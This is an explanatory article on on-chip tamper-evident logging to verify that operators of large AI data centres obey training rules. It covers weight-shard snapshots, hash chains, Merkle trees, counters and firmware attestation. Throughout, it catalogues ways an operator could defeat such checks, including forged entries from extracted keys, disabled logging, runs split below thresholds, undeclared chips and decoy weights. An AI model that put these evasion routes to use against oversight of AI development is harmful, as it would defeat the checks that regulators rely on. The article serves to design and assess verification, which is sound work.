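# Tamper-evident logging on AI chips as proof of lawful training

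## What would the log have to prove, and to whom?

Tamper-evident logging on AI chips is a proposed way to check whether the owners of large computing facilities obey rules on AI training. The chips would keep a record of their own work that the owner cannot alter without leaving signs, and an outside party would later examine that record. If the record is complete and everything in it is lawful, the owner has shown that no prohibited training took place. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a design for such a system, and several later proposals build on it. Much of the technology has not yet been built or seriously tested.

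Training turns a neural network, which consists largely of numbers called weights, into a useful model. Training software feeds data through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The total work is usually measured in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on numbers in floating-point form (a computer's version of scientific notation). The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised data-centre chips for weeks or months. That makes the chips a natural place to look for evidence, since hardware on this scale can't be copied the way data and algorithms can.

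### Same chips, different purposes

Training a model to serve the public requires the same hardware as training one for crime. Shavit points out that the two training runs differ at most in their code and data. He compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if run longer and in a different configuration, material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exists partly to tell those uses apart.

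Measurements from outside a chip can show that it is being used for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current readings. A statistical model fitted only to data from permitted work (idling, and running a finished network to answer queries) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. But the experiment treated all training as prohibited and did not try to separate approved runs from unapproved ones. It is hard to see how the current alone could reveal whether a run had a permit. Readings for a whole facility are even less detailed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power data alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate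 simulation or financial modelling. Enforcing a rule that allows some training and forbids the rest therefore requires evidence about what the chips computed.

### The operator and the inspector

Two parties matter here. The operator owns and runs the chips and wants to show that it obeyed the rules. The inspector checks the operator's claims. (The technical literature calls them the Prover and the Verifier.)

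In the domestic setting, the operator is a company and the inspector is a regulator, which can demand records and punish violations. The EU AI Act, for example, already places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* holds that outside checks are needed even when developers self-report.

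The international setting is harder. The overseers would be other states, and Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would make each state both overseer and overseen. The operator may then be a government with its own hackers and with power over the firms on its territory, perhaps including a chipmaker. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of AI training runs. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Actual diplomacy is well short of such verification. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) reported on the two governments' plans for talks in September 2026. In *US-China Verification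 of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group with researchers from both countries, examine how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

Shavit assumes in both settings that the operator is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. Such an operator may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

Under this assumption, the inspector does not have to make cheating impossible, only likely enough to be discovered. The assumption also makes refusal informative. Shavit treats an operator that turns inspectors away much as an auditor treats a firm that will not open its books. How likely discovery must be to deter cheating depends on what the operator stands to gain or lose. A company that could be prosecuted might not risk a one-in-three chance of exposure, while a state that expected a decisive strategic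 lead might accept those odds. The assumption does not cover an operator that no longer cares about appearances. If a state openly abandons an agreement, a log offers early warning at best.

### What makes a record trustworthy

Data centres already keep many logs, but *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls them "self-certifying" because the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could modify it. Proposals for on-chip logging use a few standard tools to try to break that control.

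In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the low-level software built into a device that controls how it behaves) occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory.

The chip can record a hash of the weights, so the inspector does not need to see the weights, which are among the operator's most valuable secrets. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it is infeasible to find different data with the same hash. An operator can hand over the hash of a file today and keep the file private. If the operator later produces a different file, its hash will not match.

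A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a particular secret key. The chip signs each log entry with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the entry was signed with that key and has not been changed since. A signed statement from a chip about what software it runs or what it has computed is called an attestation. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* describes how an auditor might check one kind of attestation, a certificate that a particular model gave a particular answer. The auditor traces the device's key back to the manufacturer's published certificate, checks the signature, compares the reported state of the software with an approved version, and then matches the hashes of the model and the answer. All of these steps depend on the secret key staying secret, because an operator that extracts it can sign whatever it likes.

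Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways that an inspector could find. Such a chip would be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs, rather than tamper-proof, meaning that interference fails or destroys the device. Tamper evidence can be enough against a covert adversary, and Ansari argues that it is the right standard for this purpose, on the model of IAEA safeguards. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that hardware that is only tamper-evident requires random physical inspections.

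### From a record of what happened to proof of what did not

It is much harder for an operator to prove that it did not train a model than to prove that it did, which it can do by producing the model. Harack and colleagues point out that it helps that computing power is finite and that an inspector can in principle know how much of it there is. The more of the chips' time lawful work accounts for, the less remains for anything else.

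The case for logging rests on an inference with four premises:

- every entry in the log is genuine;
- no entry is missing;
- every entry traces back to a lawful run;
- the inspector knows of every chip the operator has.

If all four premises hold, no prohibited run took place. A prohibited run would have used some of the operator's chips, all of which the inspector knows about. Since no entry is missing and every entry is genuine, the log would contain an accurate record of that run. At least one entry would then trace back to a prohibited run, which contradicts the third premise.

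The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about its premises. A numerical example makes it easier to see how they fail. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and is subject to a rule that forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP without approval. That fleet is large but realistic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring equipment designed for data centres of about that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and the fleet would be about half a percent of that total.

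Shavit assumes that an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 115,700 chip-days. The whole fleet of 100,000 chips could finish it in 28 hours, and fewer than 4,000 of them could finish it in 30 days. This is the worst case for the inspector, because real training gets less computation out of each chip.

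Now suppose that the operator secretly trains an unapproved model on 4,000 chips for a month. It can defeat the inference by breaking any one premise while the other three hold:

- **Forged entries.** The operator extracts the signing keys from the 4,000 chips and writes a month of entries that match an approved run. The log has no gaps, and everything in it points to lawful work, but those entries are false.
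- **Missing entries.** The operator stops the 4,000 chips from recording. Every entry that the inspector receives is genuine and lawful. The month's work on those chips is simply absent.
- **An unlawful run behind honest entries.** The chips record the run faithfully, and the operator passes it off as several unrelated runs, each below the threshold. Here the log is fine and the explanation of it is false.
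- **Unknown chips.** The operator buys 4,000 extra chips through a front company and trains the model on those. The log of the 100,000 declared chips is flawless.

A log is authentic if its entries are genuine, and complete if no relevant activity is missing from it. Signatures can show that a log is authentic but not that it is complete, because an entry that was never created has no signature to check. Shavit makes a similar point about companies that might volunteer hashed records of their large training runs. This would be useful practice, but it would not prove that they had trained no other models.

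The log also has to account for nearly all of the fleet's chip time. The fleet has 36.5 million chip-days available in a year, and the prohibited run needs 0.32 percent of them, so a log that accounted for 99.6 percent would still leave room for the run. The log has to cover idle time too, since a chip that the operator calls idle may be training.

### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues break the problem down in a similar way, starting from what the operator declares rather than from a log. Their framework has four subgoals:

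1. Declared uses of the chips are accurate: the operator really did what it says it did (subgoal 1.A).
2. Declared uses comply with the rules (1.B).
3. Known computing clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses (2.A).
4. There are no hidden clusters large enough for a violation (2.B).

These requirements match the four premises closely but not exactly. An inspector would use genuine entries to test whether a declaration is accurate, and tracing an entry to a lawful run covers both accuracy and compliance. Completeness corresponds to 2.A, and knowing every chip corresponds to 2.B.

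Separating accuracy from compliance is useful in practice because different people can handle each. Cankaya and colleagues distinguish capturing evidence, replaying the computation to confirm that it matches, and judging whether it was legal. They design only for the capture, with equipment that would sit on a data centre's outside connections. On-chip logging also captures evidence, mainly for 1.A and 2.A. Judging compliance requires testing the models and data, and searching for hidden clusters requires information that no declared chip can record.

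Baker and colleagues add that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a sensible cheater will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch a forged entry 99 times in 100 but a hidden cluster only 30 times in 100, the system's chance of catching such a cheater is about 30 percent. Even that estimate can be too high, because an operator might split a prohibited run evenly between hidden chips and known chips that fail to log, so that neither half looks large enough to matter. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as searching for violations half as large as the one the rule forbids.

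### Rules within reach, and rules beyond it

Once an inspector can connect log entries to an accurate history of a training run, Shavit argues, several properties of the run become checkable:

- the total compute;
- the training data, for instance whether a language model's text included code for cyberattacks;
- the methods, such as the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward);
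- the capability of the finished model, as measured on agreed tests.

Rules can combine these. One of Shavit's examples would cap a model's test scores only if its training used more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code. A government could use such checks to require reports of large runs, approval for some runs (as in the example of the 100,000 chips), or safety training before a model's release. Baker and colleagues add halts on further development when a model poses unmanageable risks.

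This all applies only to large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The limit is partly deliberate, since monitoring small-scale computing would mean intruding on ordinary people's machines. But it excludes some training that a government might badly want to check. Small models can be dangerous, and so can a modest amount of extra training on an existing large model; Shavit gives the example of vision models for terrorist drones. The limit also applies within large runs. Baker and colleagues think compliance with a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data could be verified, but not necessarily compliance with a rule covering all of it, because a violation in a small part of the data might take very little computation.

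A perfect log also would not show that the rule was good. In the example, a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is lawful whatever the resulting model can do. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold stays fixed while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months.

The log also cannot show whether a model has been copied, because it covers only how the model was trained. Shavit notes that once someone has trained a model in violation of the rules, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

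## What would the chip write down?

In Shavit's design, the chip hashes neural-network weights at random moments and logs the hashes. Weights are convenient to record because a chip that is training a model always holds some of them. A large network does not fit in one chip's memory, so training software splits the weights into shards and places one on each chip. A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and the chip updates it after every training step. Firmware that reads the memory at any moment will therefore find the shard's latest weights.

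### Taking a snapshot

Shavit's procedure has four steps:

1. At each tick of the chip's clock, there is a tiny chance that the firmware will interrupt the chip and briefly freeze its work.
2. The firmware sends a copy of the shard to the host CPU, the ordinary processor that manages the AI chip. The CPU saves the copy in the operator's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard, using a hash function that the parties have publicly agreed on.
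4. The firmware puts the hash out of the operator's reach. It can write the hash to a part of the chip's permanent memory that nothing else can write to, which suits a data centre with no outside connections. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, and stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.

The inspector can later ask the operator for the shard behind any hash.

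The timing of the snapshots has to be unpredictable. If the operator knew the schedule, it could load a permitted model's weights just before each snapshot and restore the real ones afterwards. Shavit considers letting a central server choose when to take snapshots, which might allow fewer of them. But the server's signal would have to travel through the operator's equipment, and the operator could swap the weights before passing it on.

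Shavit assumes an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. The prohibited run of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example takes about 115,700 chip-days, so it would leave about 11,600 snapshots. That total is the same whether the operator uses 4,000 chips for a month or the whole fleet of 100,000 for 28 hours, but a smaller share of the chips would hold any evidence in the shorter run. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it records at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−ft), which is 95 percent over 30 days and 11 percent over 28 hours.

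A separate recording device in a spare server slot could read the chip's memory instead of the chip's own firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read its chips' memory directly. This approach would avoid waiting for new chips, but the data would pass through several components on the way to the device, and a sophisticated operator might falsify it there. NVIDIA's current security mode for confidential work also blocks this access, so the company might have to change that mode.

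### Why one shard can identify a run

A shard may be one of thousands, and an inspector cannot tell from it alone what the others contain or how many there are. It is still very distinctive. Shavit notes that even if each weight were rounded to a single bit, a shard would have far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, a number with about 300,000 digits. The value a chip ends up with depends on the starting weights, the training settings, and the data in the order the network saw them. The same inputs lead to nearly the same shard, and an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce it by accident.

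The inspector therefore asks the operator for a training transcript that accounts for the shard. The transcript contains the settings, ordered data and intermediate weights needed to approximately repeat the run. A separate and harder question is whether an operator could invent a false transcript to fit a genuine shard.

The operator has to store the shard as well as its hash because small variations in the hardware make two repetitions of the same training steps gradually drift apart. An inspector who repeats part of a run will get slightly different weights, and their hash will look nothing like the one in the log. With the original shard, the inspector can confirm that it matches the logged hash and then measure how close the repeated run comes to it.

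### Finding the weights

All of this assumes that the firmware can locate the weights. Different training programs store them in different regions of memory, alongside data and temporary results. If the firmware hashed the wrong region, the log entry would be genuine but useless.

As one remedy, Shavit suggests that the firmware save a copy of the compiled code running on the chip, along with the region that supposedly holds the weights. An inspector could later match this code to the operator's source code and work out where the program really kept the weights. Source code is often secret, so this check might need a confidential procedure. Developers of standard libraries such as PyTorch, which many AI developers use to write training code, could make the check easier by having their software lay out memory in a simpler way to inspect.

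A more invasive remedy is to check the code before the run. A server that the inspector trusts would examine the code, confirm that it keeps the weights in a stated region of memory, and sign it. The firmware would refuse to run anything unsigned, much as an iPhone runs only apps that Apple has approved. This leaves the least doubt about the memory layout. But it also lets the inspector's server block the operator's work, and engineers would need a new signature whenever they changed the code on the chip.

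An operator might also disguise the weights. Baker and colleagues list finding disguised models and data as an open research challenge for on-chip verification. Scrambling the weights would not help much against Shavit's design, because the operator has to explain every shard in the log and a scrambled one would match no lawful transcript. A more dangerous method is to keep a lawful model in the declared region as a decoy and train the prohibited one elsewhere in the same memory. This takes spare memory, and also some computing time if the decoy is to change between snapshots as a real model would. Checking the compiled code is probably the best way to catch this, since the program has to read and update the prohibited model's weights at every step.

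The firmware could avoid the search by copying the entire memory each time. The operator would then have to account for all the temporary data too, and would need much more storage.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software that involves no weights, and Shavit sees no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a neural network. Until there is one, he would exempt some chips from weight logging, and the guarantee would cover only the remaining chips. He also raises the possibility that every chip could save occasional snapshots of its memory and code, whatever the job, so that inspectors could later determine what it was running. Of the uses other than training, inference (running a finished model) is the easiest to handle, because the weights are in memory and the firmware can record them in the same way.

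Scher and Thiergart (2024) mention a related test in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Because training keeps changing the weights and inference does not, a monitor could tell the two apart by watching whether the values in memory change. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how to implement this or how reliable it would be.

### Workload certificates

Shavit's firmware makes records that are interpreted later. Baker and colleagues outline a different design, in which software on the cluster can examine each job as it runs and the chips sign "workload certificates". A certificate might attest that particular code and data produced a trained model, or that a particular model generated a given piece of text.

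When loading a job, the operator attaches a declaration in a fixed format, stating whether the job is training or inference and where the weights, training data and users' data will be. The operator doesn't need to declare the code separately, since it has to be loaded anyway. System software then checks the declaration against the code, the data moving through the cluster, or both. For example, it could check whether the data declared as weights behaves like weights. During training, the weights should be used in the operations by which chips pool their results, and at the end they should be the cluster's main output. The software can also test whether the model, data and code have the properties that the rules require.

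The software has to monitor the work inside the cluster as well as what enters and leaves it. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could hide a prohibited model in an output that looks harmless, and that a cluster could generate its own training data instead of importing it.

They leave open who would run the checks. The system software could run them directly. The inspector could also run them under confidential computing, which uses hardware features to shield a computation from the machine's owner and attest to which program ran. The operator would then not see the full tests, and the parties could limit the answer to a few bits so that little else leaks. Or the software could sign a log of the evidence for the inspector to test later, which is close to Shavit's design.

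Snapshots need simpler software. To take one, the firmware has to find the weights, copy them and hash them, but it does not have to determine what they are for. Certificates with automatic checks need software that can recognise the model and data in any job the operator might load, including a job written to disguise them. Both designs depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with system software signed by an approved party.

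In return, certificates can cover every job from start to finish. Under Shavit's schedule, a chip has only about a 10 percent chance of recording anything on a given day, so short jobs would often go unrecorded, which is acceptable for a system aimed at very large runs. Certificates can also tie the data and code directly to the result. With a snapshot, the inspector learns nothing about the data until the operator supplies a transcript.

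The designs differ less on privacy than they appear to. A log of snapshots gives the inspector only hashes, while with certificates, software approved by the inspector has to read the operator's code and data on the chip. But Shavit's inspector eventually has to check the transcript as well. That would happen in a trusted cluster, a small, isolated set of computers that both parties trust with secret data.

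A bigger difference is that if a test turns out to be flawed, an inspector can run a better one on old shards, provided the operator has kept them. This isn't possible when a certificate contains only a verdict, so certificates that preserve the evidence seem preferable, even though they take more storage.

Parts of the certificate design already exist. Baker and colleagues cite a limited open-source version. Petrie and Aarne report that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on software that would give a credible record of how a model was trained.

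### Leaner records

A regulator that cared only about the amount of training could use a count of the chip's arithmetic operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but also the weakest against a cheating operator, because they are accessible through firmware and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Ansari describes one purpose-built alternative that would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area.

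Counts suit rules about total compute. They are also good evidence that a chip was idle, which a snapshot is not, because an idle chip may still have old weights in memory. But a count does not show which operations belonged to which run. A total of 10^25 FLOP across 4,000 chips might be one prohibited run or fifty lawful ones, so the inspector would also need to know which chips worked together.

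An accurate count can also exceed what an operator honestly declares. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP is half the size of a prohibited run. A rule based on counts would have to specify whether repeated work is included, and the inspector would need a way to confirm how much there was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists accurate logging of chip operations as an area for further research.

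Another compact record is a hash of each program the chip runs. This could help enforce a rule that certain chips run only approved software. Scher and Thiergart imagine an international authority that certifies a specific use, such as inference with the Llama 70B model on one type of server, and issues the exact code for it. A log of code hashes would show whether the operator had run anything else.

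The code hash alone is of little use for enforcing rules about training data, because the same program can train a model on medical papers or on malware. A list of forbidden programs would also be easy to evade, since any small change to a program gives it a new hash. Scher and Thiergart consider instead forbidding a type of calculation, backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight. They think this may be impossible because backpropagation is mathematically similar to other calculations that chips perform.

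Checking compliance with rules about data requires a more detailed record. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that records every training update together with hashes of the data behind it. Hashing all the weights each time would be slow, so the system first uses a fixed random projection to reduce each block of weights to a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes those. Someone could still cheat by changing the weights in a way that leaves the smaller set the same, but they would have to alter many weights at once. The system also replays a random selection of updates, which makes such widespread changes easier to catch.

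A verifier can use this record to test for either the presence or the absence of a particular text in the training data. However, the record covers only the run that the trainer chose to submit. The system also relies on software alone. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate a deliberately obscured program on its own machine. Without hardware support, that assumption looks weak against a state.

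### What logging costs

To estimate the storage for Shavit's design, suppose that each weight takes two bytes, each hash takes 32 bytes, and each chip takes one snapshot every ten days, or 36.5 a year. Shard size depends on the model and how the operator splits it, so the table gives several cases, including a copy of an H100's entire 80-gigabyte memory.

| What is saved | One snapshot | One chip for a year | 100,000 chips for a year |
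|---|---|---|---|
| Hash only | 32 bytes | 1.2 kilobytes | 117 megabytes |
| Shard of 1 million weights | 2 megabytes | 73 megabytes | 7.3 terabytes |
| Shard of 1 billion weights | 2 gigabytes | 73 gigabytes | 7.3 petabytes |
| Entire memory | 80 gigabytes | 2.9 terabytes | 292 petabytes |

The hashes are tiny, even with signatures and time stamps. The billion-weight shards are also manageable, particularly if the operator can delete them once the inspector has finished. Copying the entire memory takes 40 times as much space, but it doesn't require knowing where the weights are.

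Time is a more serious constraint, and it depends heavily on where the hashing happens. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a CPU can take up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights. Their own system hashes models on the AI chip and was up to 269 times faster. If the full speed-up applied to GPT2-XL, hashing it would take about a tenth of a second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also supports hashing on the AI chip, because moving the data to the CPU creates openings for tampering. That risk matters here because the operator owns the CPU.

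In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay during training itself. Their system lets customers audit a cloud company that further trains an existing model for them. Training took 14 to 36 percent longer on language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Most of the delay came from hashing, during which training stops.

These figures greatly overstate the overhead of Shavit's design on a single chip. In Jin and colleagues' test of the 8-billion-weight model with the least frequent hashing they tried, their system hashed the weights about every nine seconds and intermediate results at every step. Shavit's snapshots, taken once every ten days, would be more than 90,000 times rarer. The test had eight rounds of weight hashing and a total delay of 11.2 seconds, so each round added at most 1.4 seconds. Liu and Sharma's compressed fingerprints also had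 fairly low overhead for a record of every update, adding at most 19 percent to the training time and 11 percent to the memory use of a run with 2 billion weights.

The larger problem for Shavit's design is that chips in a big run work in step. Shavit warns that when one freezes, all the others may have to wait. If each snapshot stopped the whole run for one second, a run on 4,000 chips would have 400 snapshots a day and lose about half a percent of its time. A run on 100,000 chips would have 10,000 a day and lose about 11 percent. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that extra costs become a significant burden at 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require them, and 20 percent if there is high-level support.

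Freezing all the chips at once would let them share one pause, but the common signal would again give the operator a chance to swap the weights. Taking fewer snapshots would also help, but it would leave more chips without evidence. Faster hashing has neither drawback. If each pause lasted a tenth of a second, the loss on 100,000 chips would fall to about 1 percent.

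## How would an inspector know that no entry is missing?

In a year, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would record about 3.65 million snapshots. If the operator secretly trained its 10^25 FLOP model on some of those chips, about 11,600 of the snapshots would contain evidence of the training. The operator could delete those entries or stop the chips from writing them. Cryptographers have studied deletion since the 1990s and have good methods for detecting it. Those methods help much less with entries that were never written, for which the inspector needs evidence about the firmware, the power supply, and the expected number of entries.

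### Chaining the entries

The basic protection against deletion is a hash chain. Each entry carries a link, a hash of that entry combined with the previous link, so every link depends on all earlier entries.

A toy version with a three-digit "hash" can be checked by hand. For each new link, the chip multiplies the previous link by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 100, and the entries are 412, 305 and 868. The first link is 7 × 100 + 412 = 1,112, shortened to 112. The table shows the remaining links and how the links change if the operator tampers with entry 2.

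| Entry | Value | Original link | Link if entry 2 becomes 306 | Link without entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 305 | 089 | 090 | – |
| 3 | 868 | 491 | 498 | 652 |

An inspector who knows that the last link should be 491 will notice either change. In the toy version, the operator could hide the tampering by also changing entry 3 to 861, which brings the last link back to 491. With a real hash function, finding such a match is infeasible.

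The operator could also recalculate the later links and claim that the chain had always ended in 498. The chip therefore has to authenticate its links, for instance by signing them.

Even then, the operator can delete entry 3. The remaining two entries form a valid chain that ends in 089, and nothing in it depends on the missing entry. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and find that several well-known logging schemes do not prevent it.

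### Keys that change and disappear

If a chip used the same secret key for every entry, anyone who stole the key could rewrite the whole log. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme that limits the damage by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted server start with a shared key. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the new link in the log's hash chain, hashes the key to get the next one, and permanently erases the old one.

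Nobody can reverse a hash, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds the key for entry 4 but cannot work out the earlier keys or forge replacements for entries 1 to 3. The server still has the starting key, so it can recompute every later key and check the log. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for logs. The first version of Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) dates to 1998.

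The inspector has to check the code on every entry. Ma and Tsudik point out that an intruder can alter older entries, rebuild the chain, and put a valid code on the newest link using the current key. An inspector who checked only the newest code would miss the change.

Another weakness, which matters more between rival states, is that whoever holds the starting key can forge entries as well as check them, so an inspector could frame the operator. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the two abilities with public-key cryptography, which would let an inspector verify the log without being able to write to it.

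All of these schemes were designed for a machine that works properly until someone breaks into it. Schneier and Kelsey are clear that no security measure can protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. An AI chip's owner has the chip from the first day. If someone else installed the starting key before delivery, forward security would still stop an operator that defeated the chip's protections in June from rewriting the entries for January to May. But an operator planning a prohibited run would defeat the protections before training, so forward security would not protect the entries for that run.

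Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party keeping the log is untrusted from the beginning, which fits this case better. Other machines, called clients, submit events to that party, and auditors repeatedly demand proof that it has kept them. For AI chips, the firmware would be the client, the operator would keep the log, and the inspector would be the auditor. The method still relies on clients to submit events correctly, so it can prove that the operator kept what the firmware submitted but not that the firmware was running.

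### Anchors, counters and receipts

To detect whether entries are missing from the end of the log, the inspector needs to know where it should end. The operator could regularly send the latest link to someone outside its control. This anchors every entry up to that point, so the operator could cut off only later entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval as adjustable by the system's designer, and say the machine should report more often when a break-in is more likely.

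Anchoring and checking every chain separately would be clumsy for a large fleet. Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single hash called the root. With four entries, an operator can prove that entry 3 is in the tree by supplying entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The inspector recomputes the root from these and compares it with the anchored root. Crosby and Wallach's version also lets the operator prove that a new root includes everything in an older one, which exposes an operator that goes back to an earlier state and continues with a different history.

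For a log of 80 million events, proving that one event was present took 3 kilobytes with a tree of this kind, compared with 800 megabytes with a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so it could log a year of the example fleet's snapshots in about 35 minutes. The technique is well established. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses such trees. Crosby and Wallach stress that the technique fails without frequent audits, because an operator that knows nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught.

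Anchors do not reveal a missing entry if the operator intercepted it before it reached the tree. One remedy is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips securely store a count of the certificates they have produced or started to produce, and the same idea works for snapshots. In the toy example, a counter reading of 3 would show that a log with only two entries is missing one. The inspector sends a fresh random number with each request, and the chip signs the number and the count together, so the operator cannot replay an old answer. The chip could keep the count by permanently burning out tiny fuses. At one fuse per snapshot, it would use only about 180 in five years.

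A stricter remedy is the receipt in Shavit's design, where the chip stays frozen until an outside server confirms that it has the hash. An operator that blocks the message therefore stops its own chip, but a network failure would also stop lawful work. Baker and colleagues mention a looser version in which chips periodically send out their certificates and lose some functions if no confirmation arrives within an expected time.

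Many operators will want to isolate sensitive data centres from outside networks, which rules out live receipts. Counters and anchors still work. An inspector can read the counters during a visit, and staff could anchor all the logs each day by reading one 64-character Merkle root over the telephone. Schneier and Kelsey describe variants of their protocol in which a courier carries the messages on diskettes or someone reads about 22 digits over the telephone.

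Chips can also anchor one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey have machines exchange their latest links and record the links they receive in their own logs. To cut back one chip's log, an operator would then have to alter the logs of every chip that had recorded a link from the removed part. This is weaker than an outside anchor because one operator owns all the chips, but it would make cutting back a few chosen logs much harder.

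Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to combine the signatures on all the entries into one. An intruder cannot remove an entry's contribution, so the check fails if the end of the log is cut off. This works well against someone who arrives late and finds only the current signature. But an owner that controlled the storage from the first day could keep every earlier combined signature and present an old one with a log shortened to match. To prevent this, the chip would have to hold the combined signature where the owner could not copy or replace it, or use a counter as well.

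### When the logging is off

None of these methods can detect a gap in the log if the chip never took the snapshot. An operator might load firmware without the logging function, train for a month, and restore the approved firmware before an inspector arrives.

Ordinary attestation does not catch this because it reports only what is on the device at the time of the check. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same gap, known as TOCTOU ("time of check, time of use"), in small embedded devices, where malicious software can run and erase itself before the next check. Its design adds a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed and includes that record in the attestation, so the inspector learns how long the current program has been in place. The prototype is for simple microcontrollers with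 about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, so it is evidence that the idea works, but not that it would be easy to build into an AI chip.

Shavit points out that if the manufacturer once signed firmware that had no logging function, an operator could reinstall it, so the chip has to refuse older versions. An operator could also put off installing the logging firmware until just before an inspection. To address this, Shavit proposes having chips attest remotely, at an earlier date, that they have the update.

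Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that the right firmware stayed in place. They differ in how well they suit an isolated data centre:

| Option | What it adds | In an isolated data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot that nobody can disable | The chip never starts with unapproved firmware | Works |
| Counter of unsigned operation | Total time that the chip ran without approved firmware | Works; the inspector reads it on a visit |
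| Attestation queries at random times | Many surprise checks between visits | Probably ruled out |
| Electricity meters | When the chip was running | Works if the meters store their readings |

Making secure boot permanent may require only a firmware update that removes the option to turn it off. Baker and colleagues note that vendors have tried this before and left exploitable flaws.

The counter of unsigned operation would go up by one for every clock cycle that the device ran without properly signed firmware. This is attractive because the counter would record a violation even if secure boot failed to prevent it. The counter must be large enough not to reset to zero when it reaches its maximum. At a billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would reset in about four seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last for 585 years. The counter would also have to be built into the hardware, so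 it would probably require new chips.

Random queries work only if the chip has to answer before the operator can swap the approved firmware back in. That requires a live connection, which Baker and colleagues say may be incompatible with an isolated data centre. A sealed device inside the building could send the queries instead, but both parties would have to trust that device.

A meter cannot identify the firmware, so it only supplements the other options. But its readings can contradict an operator's claim that a chip was off. Such claims need checking, even though chips are sometimes off for good reasons, such as repairs. If the operator says that 4,000 chips were off for 30 days, 120,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, slightly more than the prohibited run needs.

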